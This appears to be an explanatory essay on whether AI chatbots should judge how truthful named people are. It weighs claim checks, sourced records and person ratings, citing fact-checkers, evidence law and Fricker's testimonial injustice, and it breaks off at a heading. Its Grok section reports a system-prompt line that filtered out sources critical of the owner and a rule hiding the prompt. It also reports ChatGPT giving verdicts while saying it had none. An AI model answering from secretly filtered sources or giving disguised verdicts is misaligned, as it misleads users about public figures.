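# Should AI Systems Rate the Truthfulness of Named People?

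## What it means to rate a person's truthfulness

People use chatbots to check facts and to find out whether other people are truthful. A user may paste in a line from a senator's speech and ask whether it is right, then ask whether the senator is honest. Others ask about a podcast host, or about a brother-in-law who makes claims about vaccines. Developers have to decide how a model should respond. It could assess particular statements and decline to judge the person, report what fact-checkers have found, or tell the user how far to trust the person.

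A *claim verdict* is a judgment that one particular statement is true, false or something in between. An *attributed record* is a report of what named sources have found about a person's statements, with no verdict by the model itself. A *person rating* is a single judgment, in words or as a number, of how truthful or reliable a named person is overall. Fact-checkers were arguing about grades and scores before people could ask chatbots for them, and much of the present debate repeats theirs.

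### Four questions in one

Someone who asks "Is Senator X honest?" might want to know whether something the senator said is accurate, whether the senator meant to deceive, how often the senator gets things wrong, or whether to believe the next thing the senator says. These questions can have completely different answers.

Accuracy is the easiest to define, because it depends only on whether a statement matches the facts. Suppose the senator says that 40,000 people in the state lost health coverage last year, and the true number is 14,000. The statement is false whether the senator made the number up, misheard "fourteen" as "forty", or read it in an aide's memo.

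Those three histories matter for judging intent. To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to say something you believe to be false in order to get someone else to believe it. A senator who trusted a bad memo was wrong, perhaps carelessly, but did not lie. A speaker can also say something true while trying to deceive. If a senator believes the number is 14,000 but says 40,000 to frighten voters, 40,000 may still turn out to be right because the state had undercounted. People disagree about whether to call that a lie, but few would call it honest. And a careful speaker can mislead an audience using only accurate sentences, by choosing what to leave out. So judging intent requires evidence about the speaker's mind, such as an email, a briefing the speaker attended, or a correction the speaker received and then ignored. Fact-checkers seldom have that kind of evidence, and a language model working from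 published text is unlikely to have more.

Measuring how often someone makes false statements requires knowing how many factual statements they made in total. A senator makes a huge number in a year, in committee, on television and in fundraising emails, and nobody checks them all. Nine false statements out of twenty would be alarming, but nine out of five thousand would be a better record than most people have in ordinary conversation.

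Most users probably care mainly about whether a person's next claim is true, since they usually have a claim in front of them and no time to look into it. Past errors help predict this only to a limited extent. A senator who inflates every budget figure will still give the right date for a vote, because anyone can look it up. A sincere senator who believes whatever a favorite newsletter prints will repeat its false claims in good faith. A single word or number for "truthfulness" can't show that the second senator is honest but unreliable.

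### How fact-checkers grade a statement

Professional fact-checkers mostly assess accuracy. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that started at a Florida newspaper in 2007, grades statements by politicians, pundits and advocacy groups. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), written by the site's founding editor, describes the procedure. Staff search speeches, ads, social media posts and interview transcripts for statements they can verify. They skip opinions and obvious slips of the tongue, and prefer significant claims that other people are likely to repeat and that would make a typical listener wonder whether they are true.

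*Selection* is the fact-checker's choice of which statements to check. The choice is not random, and PolitiFact does not claim that it is. *The methodologies of fact-checking*, Ballotpedia's comparison of three American organizations, cites a 2009 television interview in which Adair said that the staff check a statement when they look at it and think the speaker is wrong. This is sensible journalism, but it makes the checked statements a poor sample of everything a politician says.

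A writer then researches the claim, normally starting by asking the speaker for evidence, and publishes a list of sources with the article. The speaker has the burden of proof. PolitiFact judges a statement by the information available when the speaker made it, so later events should not change its rating. The writer recommends a rating, and a panel of at least three editors decides. Lucas Graves, a researcher who sat in on 25 of these meetings, reported that two of three votes settle a ruling, though the editors prefer to be unanimous and usually are. According to Ballotpedia's summary of his account, most meetings took ten or fifteen minutes, but a few disagreements lasted hours.

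The panel's decision is often a matter of degree. *Scaling* is the fact-checker's choice of how severely to grade a statement it finds inaccurate. PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter scale has six steps. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which Glenn Kessler ran from 2011, gave Pinocchios, named after the puppet whose nose grows when he lies.

| Scale | Grade | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True | Accurate, nothing significant left out |
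| PolitiFact | Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarifying or more information |
| PolitiFact | Half True | Partly accurate; omits important details or context |
| PolitiFact | Mostly False | Some truth in it, but ignores facts that would change the impression |
| PolitiFact | False | Inaccurate |
| PolitiFact | Pants on Fire | Inaccurate and ridiculous |
| Washington Post | One Pinocchio | Shaded or selective, no outright falsehood |
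| Washington Post | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations, possibly some factual error |
| Washington Post | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error or obvious contradiction |
| Washington Post | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |

True statements could earn a Geppetto check mark from the Post, named for the puppet's maker.

Both scales take their imagery from lying, one from Pinocchio and the other from the playground taunt "liar, liar, pants on fire". But none of the ten definitions mentions what the speaker believed. A reader who sees a flaming dial next to a senator's face could easily think PolitiFact has caught the senator in a lie, when the editors have ruled only that the statement was wrong and silly.

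Kessler came closer to judging intent with a rule about repetition. A politician who kept using a debunked statistic could get more Pinocchios for it, on the grounds that the politician now had notice of the problem. This is a pretty good stand-in for knowledge, but it means two politicians could say the same sentence and get different grades because one of them had said it before.

FactCheck.org, founded in 2003 and based at the University of Pennsylvania, refuses to use a rating scale. Its former director Brooks Jackson argued that the difference between one Pinocchio and two is a matter of personal judgment, and that there is no agreed method for placing a statement somewhere between true and false. His example, reproduced by Ballotpedia, is a senator's claim that a majority of Americans are conservative. In the relevant poll, 40 percent of Americans called themselves conservative, 35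 percent moderate and 21 percent liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later changed the rating to Half True. Jackson would have called it false, since 40 percent is not a majority, and added that conservatives were still the largest of the three groups.

Everybody here agrees about the poll, but they disagree about how to reduce it to a label for one sentence by one senator. A rating of a person has to summarize hundreds of sentences. PolitiFact displays running totals of its rulings for individual politicians, and people have long disputed what those totals mean.

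### Three answers about Senator X

An example in which a user asks "Is Senator X honest?" makes the options easier to compare. Senator X and all the statements and findings below are made up.

An answer that confines itself to claim verdicts might run:

> I can check particular statements. In March Senator X said that the education bill would cut school funding in half. The bill cuts it by 12 percent, so that claim is false. The senator's figure of 3.1 percent for state unemployment matches the official number. I can check other statements if you send them to me.

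An attributed record might run:

> PolitiFact has checked 20 of Senator X's statements since 2020. It rated 5 of them True or Mostly True, 6 Half True, and 9 Mostly False or worse. FactCheck.org has written about four others and found them all misleading. The senator's office disputes two of the PolitiFact rulings. Both organizations tend to pick statements that look doubtful, so these figures don't measure how often the senator is wrong overall.

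And a person rating might run:

> Senator X isn't very truthful. I'd give the senator about 4 out of 10 for truthfulness, lower than most senators. The senator regularly exaggerates spending figures and has repeated some after being corrected. I would double-check anything the senator says about the budget.

The claims-only answer addresses only accuracy. It is the safest of these answers in that a reader can verify every sentence, but a user who wanted to know whether to trust the senator may find it evasive. It also relies on a selection the reader doesn't see. It covers one false statement and one true one out of everything the senator has said, and a different pair would have left a very different impression.

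The attributed record comes closer to measuring how often a person says false things, but it includes a warning against treating its count as that frequency. Whether this is admirable or useless depends on what one thinks a reader can do with a figure like nine out of twenty. The record's quality depends almost entirely on which sources it includes. Dropping FactCheck.org, or adding a partisan website that has checked 200 of the senator's statements and judged every one unfavorably, would change the record even though each sentence in it would still be accurate.

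Only the rating of the person answers the question the user typed. It gives practical advice about the senator's next claim, and the advice about budget figures is arguably worth more than everything in the other two answers. But it also makes the largest claims. "Lower than most senators" implies that somebody has measured most senators in the same way, and the 4 has no unit. "Not very", in reply to a question about honesty, amounts to a charge of dishonesty, and the only support offered is that the senator repeated figures after a correction.

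### What chatbots have said about real people

Real answers have been messier than these samples. For its *ChatGPT Experiments* in 2023, the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, asked ChatGPT whether Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Barack Obama were truthful, and then whether each was a reliable source. All six answers opened with the disclaimer that, as an AI language model, it had no personal opinions, and closed by calling the question subjective. The disclaimer's wording was so uniform that GDELT suspected it was canned text.

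In between, the answers gave opinions, or something very close to them. The answer about Trump was that his false or misleading statements were "widely reported" and that, according to fact-checkers, many of his statements lacked evidence or were outright false. For Biden, it was that he had faced scrutiny "like any other political figure" and that some people thought his inaccuracies were made in good faith. For Obama, it was that he was "generally known for his honesty and integrity" and that some of the criticism of him was politically motivated.

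The answers gave ratings of all three people, least favorable for Trump and most favorable for Obama, each accompanied by a denial that it was a rating. The ordering may be right, but readers couldn't check it because the answers named no fact-checker, gave no count and cited no particular statement. The answers also mixed different meanings of truthfulness. They brought up good faith for Biden and integrity for Obama, which are matters of intent, but dealt mainly with accuracy for Trump. The closing line, that truthfulness depends on one's own beliefs and values, is wrong at least about accuracy. GDELT published only one answer to each prompt, and another run might have come out differently, but the set is still a good example of how a hedged answer can contain a verdict.

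In November 2024 an X user named Gary Koepnick asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network, who personally spread the most misinformation on the platform. As Musto reported in *Even Musk’s Grok knows* (2024), the reply identified Musk, who owns X, as "one of the most significant spreaders". The reasons given included Musk's enormous reach, his posts about politics and Covid, and changes to content moderation. The reply also included the caveats that people define misinformation differently and that the problem goes beyond any one individual. Replies to further questions listed CBS News, a CNN reporter and Mother Jones among their sources.

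This answer rates a person but includes an attributed record, and it is better supported than anything in the GDELT set. It has its own confusion, however, because "biggest spreader" measures damage, which depends on audience as well as error. Someone with Musk's following could be wrong no more often than the average user and still top the list. Musto cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, which counted at least 87 posts by Musk in 2024 that promoted election claims fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Those posts had 2 billion views in total. The count is strong evidence about spread, but it gives no error rate without the total number of posts in which Musk made a factual claim.

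Three months later, in February 2025, users noticed a new line in the system prompt of Grok 3, which xAI had released days earlier. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation, and the new line told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the line and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to Babuschkin, the employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the change once people pointed it out, and he presented the episode as proof that keeping the prompts open works.

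He had a point, since outsiders did catch the line. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) noted that the same prompt contained an instruction never to display the prompt, which fits badly with a policy of openness. Babuschkin said the instruction only kept the text from appearing in replies by accident.

The line manipulated the sources Grok used rather than ordering it to call anyone truthful. An attributed record is highly vulnerable to this kind of tampering. A model that answers from search results with one category removed can produce a calm, well-cited answer that is badly skewed, and a user who reads only the answer has little chance of noticing.

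After the reversal, Nolan put users' questions to Grok, which answered that Musk amplifies disinformation but was "not the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme." By April 13, 2025, Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump when The Decoder asked for the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Both answered that the biggest source was hard to identify, even when the site rephrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of a deliberate change, which is plausible but inferred from the outputs. The new answer may even be more defensible on its own, but the series of changes that led to it is a problem. In five months, Grok went from naming its owner, to a ban on the sources that named him, to naming him again, to saying the answer was hard to identify, and only the ban was publicly explained.

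### What developers have written down

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces the change, which groups the guidance under five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. The other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's capacity to decide for themselves, and acting with care. Several of the five are relevant to the case of Senator X.

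The most direct is objectivity. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, and should otherwise approach questions objectively. A Taiwanese report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), adds that the user must ask for a viewpoint explicitly, and that the model should not guess what the user would like. Under that rule, a user whose past chats lean left should get the same answer about the senator as one whose past chats lean right.

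The right answer is less clear. The claims-only reply and the attributed record both easily fit an objective default. The person rating fits if "Is Senator X honest?" counts as an explicit request for a viewpoint, or if one regards a well-founded rating as an objective finding, like the finding that a bridge is unsafe. Someone who rejects both readings will think the default forbids such a rating.

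Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as including being truthful about what the model is uncertain of. A bare 4 out of 10 does badly by that standard because it doesn't show how uncertain the model is. Care extends to people other than the user. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) compares the August and October versions and describes a new principle that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting, because its work also affects the people who appear in it. Senator X is one of those people. But it is unclear which professional norms apply, since reputable fact-checkers disagree about ratings. PolitiFact's editors grade statements on a six-step scale, while FactCheck.org's writers think such scales are a mistake.

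OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec already addressed harm to individuals (OpenAI, 2025). It gave inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an example of an execution error, in which the model understands the task but gets it wrong. The new version sorts risks differently. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the two versions similar overall, but noticed more emphasis on private personal information and applicable law in the new version's explanation of what the strictest rules are for. That matters more for judging the brother-in-law's reliability from a folder of text messages than for rating a senator's speeches.

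None of the new principles that 日本時事新聞 describes is specifically about judging a named person's honesty. A model has to work out what to do from general values, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for its model Claude, which Mowshowitz contrasts with the Spec as a document more about character and virtue than rules of action. One passage that bears on politicians, quoted by the commentator learntechmaury in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, expresses Anthropic's wish that Claude be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". If two senators differ sharply in how often they say false things, a model can please both camps by blurring the difference, or report it and lose one of them. The wish to be seen as fair is a reason to blur the difference, but "rightly"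 implies that the reputation should be deserved, which is a reason to report it. The passage does not specify how large a difference has to be, or who must have documented it, before Claude should mention it. Anthropic also leaves room for supplementary guidelines on specific issues, such as medical advice, cybersecurity requests, jailbreaking and tool integrations, and a guideline on assessing real people would fit among them.

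At xAI, the equivalent is the system prompt. A prompt is short and concrete, which makes it easier to check than a page of values, and the company can rewrite it quickly. The February 2025 line is a rare look at a developer's rule that directly addressed the truthfulness of named people, and it only shielded two of them. In the posts that Nolan quotes, Babuschkin explained how the line got in and why it was removed. He did not say how Grok should answer the next person who asks whether Musk tells the truth, which is what a written rule would be for.

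Written rules are only a guide to how models behave, and the published tests don't cover how they rate the truthfulness of named people. Anthropic released an automated evaluation of political even-handedness and ran it on six models, using thousands of prompts that covered hundreds of political stances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored as more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic was grading its own model alongside its rivals' models, although it published the method so that rivals could repeat the test. The prompts concern stances on issues such as taxes or border policy. A model could answer all of them even-handedly and still call one senator a liar and another "generally known for honesty" on the same evidence. Developers have since released successors to all the models in that comparison, and to the versions of ChatGPT and Grok whose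 answers about presidents and Musk are on record.

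## The case for withholding a verdict on the person

A model that does not rate people's truthfulness can still give users a good deal of information about them. Under a claims-only policy, it checks any statement a user sends but does not judge whether the speaker is honest. Under an attributed-record policy, it also reports what named sources have found about the speaker and leaves the conclusion to the user.

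Defenders of fact-checking were arguing for judging claims rather than people years before the release of ChatGPT. Critics had complained that fact-checkers choose statements unsystematically and so give a false picture of how honest each politician is. According to *Checking PolitiFact’s Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021), the media researcher Michelle Amazeen replied that fact-checking is meant to inform people about public claims, not to tell them "who lies most". *Why PolitiFact’s “True/False” Percentages Are Meaningless*, a Current Affairs article from the 2016 presidential campaign, was much less sympathetic to fact-checkers but reached a similar position, and urged them to drop percentages for people entirely.

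### Reasons to stop at the claim

A model has even less access to a speaker's intent than a reporter does. A reporter can phone the senator's office, ask where a number came from and notice a strange answer. Even so, reporters are cautious about accusing people of lying. Nieminen and Sankari searched a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks published between 2007 and 2019 for accusations of lying made without evidence of an intent to deceive. They found no accusations of lying, with or without such evidence, though they didn't count "Pants on Fire" as one. If an organization with researchers and editors who can call the speaker's office avoids the charge, a chatbot working from search results has little justification for making it.

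A good record for accuracy doesn't settle the question of intent either. Current Affairs points out that Bill Clinton ranked as the most truthful politician on PolitiFact's scorecard. The magazine regards him as one of the most willfully deceptive politicians of all time, on the grounds that he chose narrowly accurate sentences that misled listeners. Even if that opinion of Clinton is wrong, a rating that adds up accurate sentences can miss this kind of deception.

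A low rating could also lead people to dismiss true statements, because it applies to everything a person says, including on subjects nobody has checked. Suppose that Senator X gets 40 percent of budget figures right and 95 percent of statements about the state's roads and bridges. Fact-checkers have looked only at the budget figures, so a model gives the senator 4 out of 10. The senator then warns that a bridge has failed its inspection. A user who remembers the rating might ignore the warning and drive across the bridge, even though the senator is usually right about bridges.

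Labeling someone untruthful also leads people to dismiss that person's false statements, which is the label's purpose. Whether it helps on balance depends on how well it predicts the truth of the person's next claim on the same subject. The bridge example is therefore a strong argument against an overall score, but a much weaker one against a specific warning such as "double-check this senator's budget figures".

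The case is strongest for private people. When a user asks whether a brother-in-law is a liar, the evidence is usually whatever the user has typed or pasted in. The user chose it, often during a quarrel, and may have left out the messages in which the brother-in-law was right. There is no public record to compare it with, and the brother-in-law doesn't know that anyone is asking. PolitiFact normally begins by asking the speaker for evidence, and a senator who dislikes the result can dispute it publicly. Some fact-checkers elsewhere don't contact the speaker, partly because they fear political pressure, but they publish their findings, so the speaker can answer them. A chatbot gives its opinion of a brother-in-law in a private conversation, so he may notice that the user has stopped believing him without knowing why.

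Searching the web for a private person can make a verdict on their truthfulness less reliable, since the model may find someone else with the same name, or give too much weight to one old court filing because nothing else is online. Assessing only the person's claims avoids most of these problems. If a user asks whether their brother-in-law is truthful after he makes a false claim about vaccines, the model can explain that the claim is false and give the evidence, which is probably what the user needs to discuss it with him.

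Withholding a verdict is harder to defend when a user is about to send money to someone they met online, because a refusal to judge could cost them that money. But a model that assesses only claims can still be blunt about the messages. It can point out that the story has changed twice, that the photograph belongs to someone else, and that requests for gift cards are typical of fraud. This warns the user without assessing the suitor's character in general, although the difference is small.

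Finally, one chatbot may give much the same answer to millions of people, separately and with no byline. By contrast, a columnist who calls a senator dishonest has readers who know the columnist's politics, and other columnists will disagree in print. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's example of a teacher's grades, which have power over students largely because other people, such as employers, take notice of them. A chatbot's rating of 4 out of 10 would have similar power if voters, employers and relatives all consulted it. The chatbot's mistakes would also fall on the same people repeatedly, whereas the mistakes of a thousand columnists partly cancel out.

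Because an AI system's rating of a person could reach many users, a developer should want stronger evidence before issuing one, and a way to correct mistakes becomes more important. Scale alone doesn't make ratings bad, since it would also multiply the benefit of a correct one.

### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term *testimonial injustice* for the wrong done when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. In the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity, such as race, sex or class.

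Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in Alabama in 1935, is on trial for raping a white girl. His lawyer shows that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson because they share the town's assumption that black men lie, and their failure to believe him is part of the wrong they do him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes this wrong as a harm to someone in their capacity as a knower, a person who has knowledge to give to others.

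Fricker thinks prejudice usually makes a hearer find a speaker slightly less credible, and seldom makes the hearer reject something plainly believable. In close cases, that small loss of credibility is enough to turn belief into disbelief. A low rating from a chatbot could have the same effect on an undecided listener.

A mistaken rating would not always be testimonial injustice, however. Fricker excludes honest mistakes, even careless ones. In her example, a philosopher looks up an academic on the web, finds the name listed under medical sciences, and assumes the person is a doctor, when the academic actually specializes in medical ethics. The philosopher therefore gives too little weight to the academic's criticism of a theory in ethics. Fricker holds that this is not testimonial injustice, however careless the search, because the philosopher was stupid rather than prejudiced. A model that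 confuses two people called John Miller makes the same kind of mistake. The one who is misrated may be just as unhappy as a victim of prejudice, but he has a complaint of negligence rather than testimonial injustice.

It is harder to say whether a model can be prejudiced in the relevant sense. Fricker holds that stereotypes can affect a hearer's judgment through socially shared images and associations, even if the hearer doesn't believe them. A model trained on human writing could plausibly learn to associate a dialect, a job or a party with unreliability, whether or not it has beliefs. Researchers who tested models with cues about a speaker's job have warned against using models to rank people's credibility. If the senator's rating falls because of who the senator is rather than what the senator got wrong, Fricker's concept applies quite directly, and the developer is the obvious party to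 blame.

In *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition*, Crawford explains the wrong differently, drawing on T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Roughly, Scanlon holds that people owe it to each other to act in ways they could justify to everyone affected, and Crawford locates the wrong in a failure to meet that standard. This suggests testing a chatbot's answer by asking whether the developer could defend it to the brother-in-law's face. The developer could easily defend "Your vaccine claim is false, and these are the trials that show it," but not "I gave you a 4, based on some texts your relative sent me."

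But Fricker's theory is a poor foundation for refusing all ratings. Fricker says a hearer's obvious duty is to give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence supports. A low opinion of someone with forty well-documented falsehoods does that person no testimonial injustice. Treating the same person as no less credible than a careful speaker would fail that duty. This harms listeners, but Fricker would not normally call it an injustice, since being believed too much usually does a speaker no harm as a knower. So testimonial injustice is a reason to withhold ratings where the evidence is thin or where the person's identity might be biasing the judgment, which describes the brother-in-law's case much better than that of a senator with a twenty-year record.

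### What a jury may not hear

US courts have long dealt with a similar question. Juries have to decide whom to believe, and many courts don't allow lawyers to help them by calling an expert on lying.

An appeal over a bank robbery in Tulsa supports withholding a verdict on the person. Prosecutors accused Stanley Hill of driving the getaway car, and at his trial an FBI agent testified about Hill's recorded interview. The agent had taken specialized courses in interrogation and had conducted over a thousand interviews. He told the jury that Hill's answers were "partial truths, at best". Hill had sworn to God that he was telling the truth, and the agent said that people who bring their faith into validating a statement are being deceptive. The jury convicted Hill. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit reversed the conviction in *United States of America v. Stanley Eugene Hill* (Lucero,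 2014), even though Hill's lawyer had not objected to the testimony at trial.

Lucero gave several reasons for the rule against such testimony. An expert who judges credibility takes over the jury's job. Jurors don't need the help, since they can tell for themselves that a man who keeps changing his story may be lying. And an impressive expert can influence them too much. The court applied the rule to experts who attack a witness's credibility as well as those who vouch for it, rejecting the prosecution's argument that the rule covered only vouching. It also found that the other federal appeals courts that had considered the issue agreed with it. Nine years later the same court restated the rule in an opinion by Bacharach (2023), in a case where two experts had allegedly commented on a defendant's credibility.

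The fear of undue influence applies fully to chatbots, because a model is fluent and seems to have read everything, and most users can't tell a well-founded rating from a guess. The rule also fits the claims-only policy well, since it excludes an expert's opinion of the person telling a story but allows evidence that bears on whether the story is true. The same jury heard another agent testify about which towers the suspects' phones had contacted, and Hill did not challenge that testimony on appeal.

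A related rule complicates this picture. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 608. Evidence of Character and Conduct of Witness* (2010) lets one witness attack another's character for truthfulness by giving an opinion or reporting a reputation. A neighbor who has known the witness for years can tell the jury that the witness is an untruthful person, which is effectively a rating of the person. Evidence of the witness's truthful character is allowed only after someone has attacked it. Minnesota's courts let the neighbor say whether they would believe the witness under oath, which, according to a comment published by the Minnesota Legislature, brings those courts "very close" to allowing opinions on credibility itself.

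Rule 608 is stricter about specific past lies. A party generally can't use outside evidence of them just to show that a witness is untruthful by character, although a lawyer may ask about them in cross-examination if the judge agrees. So the court may hear a neighbor's overall opinion of the witness's honesty but not see the documents behind it, while a claims-only model does nearly the opposite. The limit is meant to prevent confusion, wasted time and unfair prejudice. Lawyers may still contradict the testimony itself or show that the witness is biased. Anyone who cites courtroom practice against person ratings should acknowledge that courts admit some, provided that they come from someone who knows the witness and whom the other side can question.

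A chatbot fails both conditions. Users can ask it follow-up questions, but its replies may not reveal how it arrived at a rating. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) makes the same point about AI evidence in general, that an AI process cannot be cross-examined. The committee, which advises the federal courts, had proposed a rule that would hold AI output to the standards for expert testimony when no expert presents it. In May 2026 the committee decided to study the proposal further instead of recommending it. The latest draft of the rule would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result.

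The analogy fails because jurors watch the witness, hear both sides, see the exhibits and consider one question for hours or days, while a chatbot user may have only a ten-second clip and little time. The jury's ability to decide for itself is a good reason to keep an expert quiet, but a chatbot user often lacks that ability because he has never seen the record and won't look for it. Lucero recognized exceptions for knowledge that jurors lack, such as a psychiatrist's evidence that a defendant has a disorder that causes him to tell false, self-aggrandizing stories. A count of a senator's corrected statements seems closer to that kind of knowledge than to an agent's hunches about people who swear to God. There is also no jury for the chatbot to displace, so if it says nothing, the decision passes to whoever the user asks next.

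### Are claims any safer?

So far this case has assumed that a model can reliably judge a statement. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist, and Ryden Butler attacked that assumption in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They accused fact-checkers of combining several facts and giving them a single grade, and of rating predictions before the outcomes were known. They argued that such habits come from a naive belief that political facts are unambiguous. A fact-checker who holds this belief can't see an honest disagreement, so a politician's differing version looks like a lie.

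Donald Trump claimed that Hillary Clinton wanted to "essentially abolish the Second Amendment." PolitiFact rated the claim false because it found no evidence that Clinton had ever said she wanted to repeal the amendment. The magazine Current Affairs objected that whether the claim is true depends on what the amendment protects. Someone who reads the amendment as an unrestricted right to own guns may think that almost any regulation abolishes it.

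In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) defended fact-checkers, arguing that Uscinski and Butler had made the same selection error they complained about, because they took some of their examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also argued that they had generalized too far and had not counted how often the faults occurred, and presented a study showing high consistency in fact-checking. Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

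Fact-checkers may agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone doesn't prove accuracy. The possibility of shared bias doesn't prove inaccuracy either, and Amazeen was right to ask for counts. Nieminen and Sankari later supplied some. In 279 of the checks they sampled, or 33 percent, PolitiFact had given one grade to a statement containing several claims. In 92 checks, or 11 percent, it had rated something they considered uncheckable, such as a prediction or a vague remark. Their coding was less reliable for whether a statement was checkable than for whether it contained several claims. These are real faults in how PolitiFact selects and groups claims, but most of the sample had neither fault, and the study did not test whether PolitiFact's findings were correct.

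A chatbot can avoid the bundling problem fairly easily. If a politician calls an opponent "an ex-convict and an immigrant", to borrow Nieminen and Sankari's example, the chatbot can check each half separately instead of giving the whole statement one rating. It can also decline to grade predictions. Contested causes and meanings are harder, and here the chatbot should explain the disagreement without favoring a side through its tone.

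The critique therefore weakens person ratings more than careful claim verdicts, because a rating combines all the bundled claims and doubtful grades behind it without showing them. But Uscinski and Butler's argument, accepted in full, would also leave a claims-only model able to give very few verdicts about politics.

### Reporting the record

Researchers often take a fact-checker's verdict as proof that a statement is false. *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, 2024) recommends that they use more modest descriptions instead, for example that fact-checkers dispute the statement. This resembles an attributed record such as "PolitiFact rated this False in 2023", which remains accurate even if PolitiFact was wrong.

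A record tells the user more than a rating does. "PolitiFact checked 20 statements between 2020 and 2026, nine of the last twelve about the budget" shows how much evidence there is, how old it is and which subjects it covers. With links, the user can open the two or three checks that matter and see whether the senator's mistakes were serious or just technicalities. The senator's staff can dispute a particular entry, which they can't do with a score of 4. A good record will also sometimes show that there is hardly any evidence, which a confident rating would hide.

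The record can serve this purpose only if it names its sources. In 2023, ChatGPT said that Obama was "generally known for his honesty and integrity", which is phrased as a report of what other people think but doesn't identify them. Rule 608's drafters noticed the same problem with witnesses, remarking that people who testify about a reputation often seem to be "giving their opinions, disguised somewhat misleadingly as reputation".

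Even a well-sourced record depends on a judgment about which sources to include. For example, LegBranch's *Are Members of Congress “Truthful?”* (2013) discusses a count of PolitiFact ratings in which Republicans received the two worst grades about three times as often as Democrats. It also describes research by the political scientist Tracy Sulkin, who compared the issues in candidates' campaign ads with the bills they later introduced or cosponsored. On that measure of keeping promises, the parties did not differ. A model asked about the honesty of members of Congress could accurately cite either finding, but the two would leave users with very different impressions. Citing both and warning that they measure different things is better, but someone still has to decide that these two belong in the answer.

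A developer can limit this discretion by fixing the list of sources before anyone asks about a particular person, publishing it, and using it for everyone. The model would then report every relevant check on the list, including those favorable to the speaker. The list still wouldn't be neutral, but it would be much harder to adjust when the results embarrass a friend or an owner, as happened with Grok in February 2025. Attributing a claim to its source also doesn't remove the legal risk, since someone who repeats a false accusation can be liable for it.

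### When the record is lopsided

The main objection to withholding a verdict is that it can mislead. Journalists call this problem *false balance*, which means presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favors one. *Fact-checking, False Balance and ‘Fake News’* argues that journalists' reluctance to judge their sources has traditionally made it harder for them to separate fact from fiction. A chatbot could easily repeat the mistake. For example, Senator X might have made dozens of false statements and repeated many after corrections, while Senator Y made two and withdrew both. If a user asks about each senator and the chatbot answers both times, "I can check particular statements", neither answer is false, but a reasonable user would conclude that the senators are about equally truthful.

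Current Affairs scorns percentages, but it grants that Trump "clearly" tells an astonishing number of lies and objects only to putting a figure on it. This is a sensible position, but saying that someone tells an astonishing number of lies is still rating the person, in words. Someone who agrees with the magazine has no reason to forbid a model from giving a verbal summary when the evidence is overwhelming.

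One reply is that a model that declines to rate anybody makes no comparison, so it can't make a false one. That is logically correct, but readers may still conclude that the senators are equally truthful. A better reply is that the model can explain its refusal and then offer the findings. This replaces the claims-only policy with an attributed record, at least for public figures, and it's probably the right concession. The record shows the contrast between the senators without the model stating it.

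A defender of withholding can also ask who decides when a record is lopsided enough to justify a verdict on the person. If the model decides case by case, it first has to judge the person's overall truthfulness, which the policy was meant to avoid. A developer could instead set a threshold in advance, such as a minimum number of checks by several organizations with most of the findings pointing the same way. Courts similarly treat criminal convictions for dishonesty or false statement separately from other past misconduct, and lawyers can use them to challenge a witness. A model could likewise report a perjury conviction, because another body has already heard both sides and reached a finding. But few politicians have been convicted of perjury, and no court has ruled on most of their claims about subjects such as the budget.

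The hardest cases for an attributed record are those in which a standard caveat hides a difference between two people. If the model attaches "fact-checkers tend to pick doubtful statements" to both senators' records, a reader may discount both equally. The caveat applies to both, but doesn't explain why Senator X kept repeating figures after seeing the corrections and Senator Y stopped. A record that includes those corrections gives the user evidence, missing from a count of verdicts, about how each senator treats the truth.

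## The case for rating people by their track record

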